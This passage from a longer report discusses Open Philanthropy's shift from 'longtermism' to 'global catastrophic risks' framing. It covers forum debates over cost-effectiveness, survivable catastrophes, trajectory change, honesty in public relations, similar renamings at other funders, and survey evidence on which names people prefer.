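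Ryan Greenblatt went much further, arguing that if AI goes well, people now alive might live indefinitely and have lives more than a thousand times better than today's. On that assumption, reducing GCRs would "wildly outcompete" the usual ways of helping people alive today. In the worked example, lives a thousand times better would lower the required cut in risk from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 12 million. This argument doesn't depend on counting future generations, but it relies on another very large and speculative benefit, which someone who distrusts longtermism for being speculative is unlikely to accept. Greenblatt thought that donors differed mainly in how many strange-sounding conclusions they would follow, and less in whether they counted future people. He also conceded that on some versions of his view, hastening AI might do more good than making it safer.

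*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, another forum post, compares the rough cost of saving one human life or its equivalent across causes, counting only current lives: $375 for work on AI, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for biosecurity, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health charities such as those that distribute bednets. At face value, AI work is twelve times as cost-effective as the global health charities. The author still considered existential risk work and the alternatives approximately equal, and concluded that strongly preferring existential risk work depends either on caring about future people or on debatable assumptions about how far money can reduce the risk and how much animals matter.

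### Where longtermism still makes a difference

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025), a post on the forum, goes further than Zabel. It argues that longtermism is unnecessary for most high-priority work, including preventing existential risks, and that people should spend their time on particular problems instead. It accepts one likely exception, work to make the far future better rather than only to ensure that there is one. Even there, a longtermist would need some way to predict an action's effects and some reason to think they would last.

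Thornley disagreed in the comments, citing his own paper with Shulman. The more optimistic of its calculations implied that reducing existential risk saves a present person's life for about $9,000, while the same money spent on preventing malaria would save about two. He concluded that the choice between them does depend on concern for future people. Another commenter replied that if $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, reduced existential risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, at $325 each. The two results differ by a factor of almost 28, mostly because they assume different amounts of risk reduction for the money. The post's author called the assumption in Thornley's paper "pretty vibes-based", and Thornley accepted that there is little evidence to guide such estimates.

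One commenter found it hard to explain how Open Philanthropy had come to work on AI safety and biosecurity without giving a large role to writing about longtermism. The author agreed that it had motivated many people, but saw a 10% to 40% chance that it had also driven away less philosophical people who would have done useful work. Another commenter expected longtermism to matter more in future. For now, this commenter thought, there are cheap ways to reduce existential risk that anyone should support, but within a few decades governments and others may have done these things, leaving only projects that make sense to longtermists.

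Longtermism may already affect which risks a funder chooses. The author credited this point to Max Nadeau, who had joined Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team in October 2023. The author agreed with Nadeau that a person need not be a longtermist to support work on GCRs, but that longtermism clearly mattered to how a funder such as Open Philanthropy weighed existential risks against lesser catastrophes.

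Nuclear war is the clearest case. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Preventing such a war is therefore a good way to save lives in the near term but a less efficient way to protect the far future. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strongly longtermist government with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. They expect it would also build refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, which would do little for most people alive today.

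They argue that these differences would have only a small effect on total existential risk, because a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have paid for the best work on AI and pandemics. Governments currently spend too little for a private funder to rely on this. The funder has to choose which risks to reduce first, and its choice can depend on whether it aims to save the most lives soon or to protect the long-run future.

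## Objections from the effective altruism community, and the replies

On 27 November 2023, Barnes posted "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift" on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post was about a trend he had noticed across the movement over about six months, and his first example was the new name of Open Philanthropy's capacity building team. He called himself "pretty uncertain" and guessed that talking about GCRs would bring more people and money to work that longtermists value. We can't tell from the thread how many people held each view. The post's score of 156 is a poor guide to agreement, since a commenter called Arepo upvoted it and then disputed most of it.

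### Catastrophes that leave survivors

One of Barnes's objections drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose one catastrophe kills 99% of the world's 8 billion people and another kills everyone. For someone who counts only people alive today, the second is about 1% worse, with 8 billion deaths instead of 7.92 billion. For a longtermist, the second is much worse if the 80 million survivors of the first eventually rebuild. If a trillion more people would otherwise have lived, extinction means the loss of 1,008 billion lives, 127 times as many as in the first catastrophe. Both events are global catastrophes, and Barnes thought that people who looked only at global catastrophic risks would mostly miss the difference.

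The factor of 127 holds only if the survivors are certain to recover. If they have a 10% chance of never recovering, the expected loss from the lesser catastrophe is about 108 billion lives, and extinction is only about nine times as bad. The lesser catastrophe may then matter as much as extinction to a longtermist if it is likely enough, as Beckstead argued in 2015.

In reply to Barnes, a commenter called titotal argued that GCRs might be "many, many orders of magnitude" more likely than extinction. Titotal found it easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world's population, but thought one deadly enough to kill everyone would probably burn out before it reached bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Another commenter, Pablo, thought GCRs should be compared with existential catastrophes, which need not kill everyone. A virus that spared only people in extremely remote places might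 still destroy humanity's long-term potential. Titotal asked how, since the survivors could still learn to read and would face less danger from climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. Pablo answered that a species of a few thousand people would stay vulnerable for a long time, and that the total risk it faced until it recovered was what mattered.

Titotal and Pablo were mostly discussing different disasters. Titotal started from a virus that leaves 4 billion people alive, and Pablo ended with fewer than one survivor in a million. Neither said much about Barnes's example, which falls between the two with 80 million survivors. Titotal gave no figures for "many, many orders of magnitude". Ord's estimates imply that a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, a difference of less than two orders of magnitude. Pablo added that people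 or machines might deliberately aim at extinction and could then pursue the survivors, which a virus cannot do. If so, the distinction between a global catastrophe and an existential one matters less for AI than for natural pandemics.

Arepo thought Barnes had relied too much on the condition that humanity recovers, and that effective altruists were "far too sanguine" about what would follow a collapse. Arepo argued that even recovery would not be enough for a longtermist, because most of the future's value depends on humanity eventually settling other star systems. In Arepo's view, longtermists had concentrated on extinction and neglected the lasting damage that lesser catastrophes might do. If people were now taking those catastrophes seriously, Arepo welcomed it on longtermist grounds. But the broader name did not by itself correct this neglect at Open Philanthropy, whose main subjects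 stayed the same.

### Futures that survive but fall short

A trajectory change is a lasting improvement in how good the future is, as distinct from ensuring that humanity has a future. Barnes pointed out that humanity could prevent every global catastrophe and still achieve only 1% of its potential. In his illustration, preventing extinction moves the world from 0% to 1% of its potential, and moving it from 1% to 100% would add 99 times as much value.

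MacAskill took up this idea in 2025 in "Better Futures", a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), a supplement to the series, approximates the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. As an invented example, if the chance of surviving is 80% and a surviving world would achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future, the expected value is 8% of that best future. Certain survival would raise it to 10%, while a perfect future with the same chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

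No funder can bring about either of those outcomes, so it is more useful to compare small steps. On the same figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point does as much good as raising flourishing by an eighth of a point, though it is hard to know whether any grant could raise flourishing by that much. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and he places the two "in the same ballpark of priority". That conclusion is far weaker than Barnes's factor of 99 suggests, but it would still be a serious objection to a portfolio that funded only work on survival.

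Open Philanthropy's old aim of a long-lasting and positive future plainly covered trajectory change, but the new name does not. Staff met the same problem in 2025, when they renamed the AI program partly to make room for work on unusually good outcomes. Barnes feared that a focus on GCRs would also neglect institutional reform, research into which causes matter most, and "patient" philanthropy, which invests money now to give more later. The renamed portfolio gained a team for comparing causes in the same year, which is some evidence against his concern about cause research. Nobody has published a list of projects that lost funding because they did not fit the new name.

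Barnes also suggested that survival could be bad. If the future holds more suffering than good, for example because factory farming continues indefinitely, then flourishing in MacAskill and Trammell's model is negative, and raising the chance of survival makes the expected result worse. Vasco Grilo replied to Barnes in January 2026 that this applies equally to preventing extinction. That seems right, so the objection applies to most of what the portfolio funded under either name. The old name did at least refer to the long-run future, and the objection is about the quality of that future.

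### Honesty and public relations

Barnes guessed that concern about public relations explained the changes "almost entirely". He thought it was "somewhat deceptive" if organisations had dropped the word for marketing reasons while their longtermist motives stayed the same. He wrote that it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason without being open that you want them to do it for another. He also found it disorienting that the movement had gone so quickly from promoting longtermism, with much hype around MacAskill's book, to almost disowning the word. He did not mention the explanation Cotra had given him a month earlier.

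Arepo answered that the earlier messaging had been more dishonest. Some writers had urged effective altruists to tell people that existential risks might kill them and everyone they know. Arepo considered this misleading from anyone who took only human extinction seriously, and thought Zabel's essay was misleading in the same way. By that standard, "global catastrophic risks" is an honest name only if the funder also cares about catastrophes with many survivors.

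Zabel replied to Barnes two days after he posted. She said public relations was not her main reason, and offered as evidence that she had written and shared a draft of her essay in summer 2022, before *What We Owe the Future* came out and before FTX collapsed. The bad publicity that followed therefore cannot have prompted her argument, but it may have influenced the decision to rename the portfolio, which came about a year after the draft and involved other people. Zabel said that recruiters mostly wanted to talk about GCRs or AI, and had kept using less accurate words out of habit. She had since moved further towards "GCR" because she increasingly believed that powerful AI would arrive soon. These reasons concern accuracy, but her essay had also argued that the old terms put capable people off, which a critic could fairly call a marketing reason.

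The 2021 renaming of Berger's portfolio also counts against Barnes's guess. Well before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy had replaced one philosophical label with a plainer description of the work. It already had the same reason to replace "Longtermism", although it waited two years.

In her reply to Barnes, Kosoy objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that talk of GCRs was only for outsiders. She thought the new wording helped to build "a broader coalition" that included non-longtermists like her. Her reply shows that the new name suits some people in the field better than the old one, but not how many, or why Open Philanthropy made the change. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists in its sample as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism. That description rests mainly on two questions, about whether the movement's shift towards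 longtermist causes was good and whether those causes should be its main focus, and people can have doubts about both while still accepting the philosophy.

There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy's leaders were thinking about reputation. In March 2024 Berger wrote that he wanted "a little more independence from a community and brand" that the organisation could not control and did not want to. He regretted not having objected to the purchase of Wytham Abbey, which people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" and which had damaged the reputations of many who had no part in it. Smith writes in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the association with effective altruism put the organisation years ahead on AI safety, but also helped make it a target for critics in the industry.

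Berger wrote this at least six months after the renaming. He was writing about effective altruism, not longtermism, and describing a question he still meant to think about. His wish fits the capacity building team's new name better than the portfolio's, though not perfectly, because the sister program kept "effective altruism" in its name for longer. By 2025, however, Open Philanthropy's website no longer listed any program with those words in its name.

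Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, said in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. The earlier date coincides with the renaming, but his claim was mainly about grants rather than the name change, and the episode's introduction calls it "pretty one sided".

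### Similar changes at Giving What We Can and Longview

Barnes thought similar changes at several organisations suggested a common cause. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had changed the name of its cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" and started a Risks and Resilience Fund. The Longtermism Fund, which it had set up in 2022 with the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund.

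Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, told Barnes that he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see the movement turn away from it. But he denied that public relations had motivated his own organisation's change. He said it wanted a category for both donors who hoped to protect future generations and donors who hoped to help people alive today, and that it would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists. He also said that Zabel's essay had helped to persuade Giving What We Can, so its change was not independent of Open Philanthropy's.

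Townsend's explanation of the fund's new name is less complete. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) said that Giving What We Can had stopped managing the fund's communications to reduce a conflict of interest, since it was now evaluating the fund. This explains the change of ownership, but not why Longview chose a name without "longtermism". The report said there was no "material change to the fund's grantmaking". It also announced that the Risks and Resilience Fund would split its money equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had kept its name. Donors who gave to reduce catastrophic risks were therefore also supporting a fund openly focused on the long term.

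### What newcomers learn

Barnes shared Donders's worry that people recruited directly into GCR careers would not switch if another cause became more important. In his example, longtermism is the only good reason to put GCRs first, and it turns out to be false. Zabel agreed that some of his concerns deserved a lot of weight. Greenblatt was undecided about the change, but could imagine it crowding out the larger idea that this might be the most important century in history.

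The same disagreement came up in discussion of another forum post, *We should say more than x-risk is high*. One participant thought the risk was high enough for common-sense morality to justify the work. Another replied that "our situation could change" or "our priorities could change", and wanted people to make both cases. None of these writers had evidence about what recruits do later. A good test would follow people who came in by each route and count how many switched causes when the arguments changed.

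Stephen Clare suggested to Barnes that the movement could talk about caring for future generations instead. That phrase preserves the difference between a catastrophe humanity recovers from and one it doesn't. Clare also thought it had warm associations and links to environmentalism and indigenous worldviews. Some evidence suggests that people are open to the idea. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports this effect in three preregistered studies that taught people the arguments for longtermism. But those studies tested explanations, and a name has to work without an explanation. Clare's phrase would also have kept the emphasis on distant benefits that Berger wanted to avoid.

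### Which name people prefer

In most of the argument about public relations, people assumed that "global catastrophic risks" was the more attractive name. David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities (not the Ian David Moss of the cost-effectiveness debate) told Barnes that he knew of no study testing this directly. His team had run related tests for various organisations, often with surprising results, and was looking for funding to investigate the question properly.

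Open Philanthropy partly funded the research. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists a grant of $88,240 in April 2024, under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. According to the project's fundraising page, Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, the team had run its first studies by August 2024. The results came too late to guide the renaming, but they help show whether the new name was more popular than the old one.

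Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults to rate several ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". It randomly assigned 690 of them to see only names, 696 to see only descriptions and 710 to see both. "Longtermism" did poorly in all three groups, and respondents chose it as their least favourite more often than any other item. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did at least moderately well in all three. Among respondents who saw only names, it rated just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving".

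In a second study, about 1,200 British adults rated names accompanied by descriptions. Moss gave these averages in the comments:

| Name | Mean rating (out of 7) | Share of people expected to rate "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even "longtermism" had a slightly favourable average. "Effective altruism" scored about as well as "effective giving". On popularity alone, Open Philanthropy therefore had a stronger case for dropping "longtermism" from its names than for dropping "effective altruism".

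The British ratings depend on the descriptions as well as the names. In the American study, Rethink Priorities described longtermism as concerned with a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk reduction listed threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ratings from Americans who saw only names are better evidence about the names themselves. Moss suggested that "longtermism" might be unclear, or might put people off because it sounds like an ideology. Each respondent also rated several items, which encourages comparison, whereas someone reading a job advertisement sees only one name. Liking a name also doesn't mean that someone would change career because of it. "Longtermism" still did badly among younger people, but they disliked it less than older people did, which matters to a team that funds university groups.

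Moss was right to distrust guesswork. Rethink Priorities posted six questions about its results on the prediction site Manifold, and forecasters got four of them wrong. For instance, they gave a 67% chance that the British would prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction". *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) later tested taglines for effective altruism and found that those containing "doing good better" did worse than others. Moss has since called longtermism "distinctively unpopular" as a framing. His team's next study will compare messages about effective altruism with messages about AI and look at who each kind recruits.
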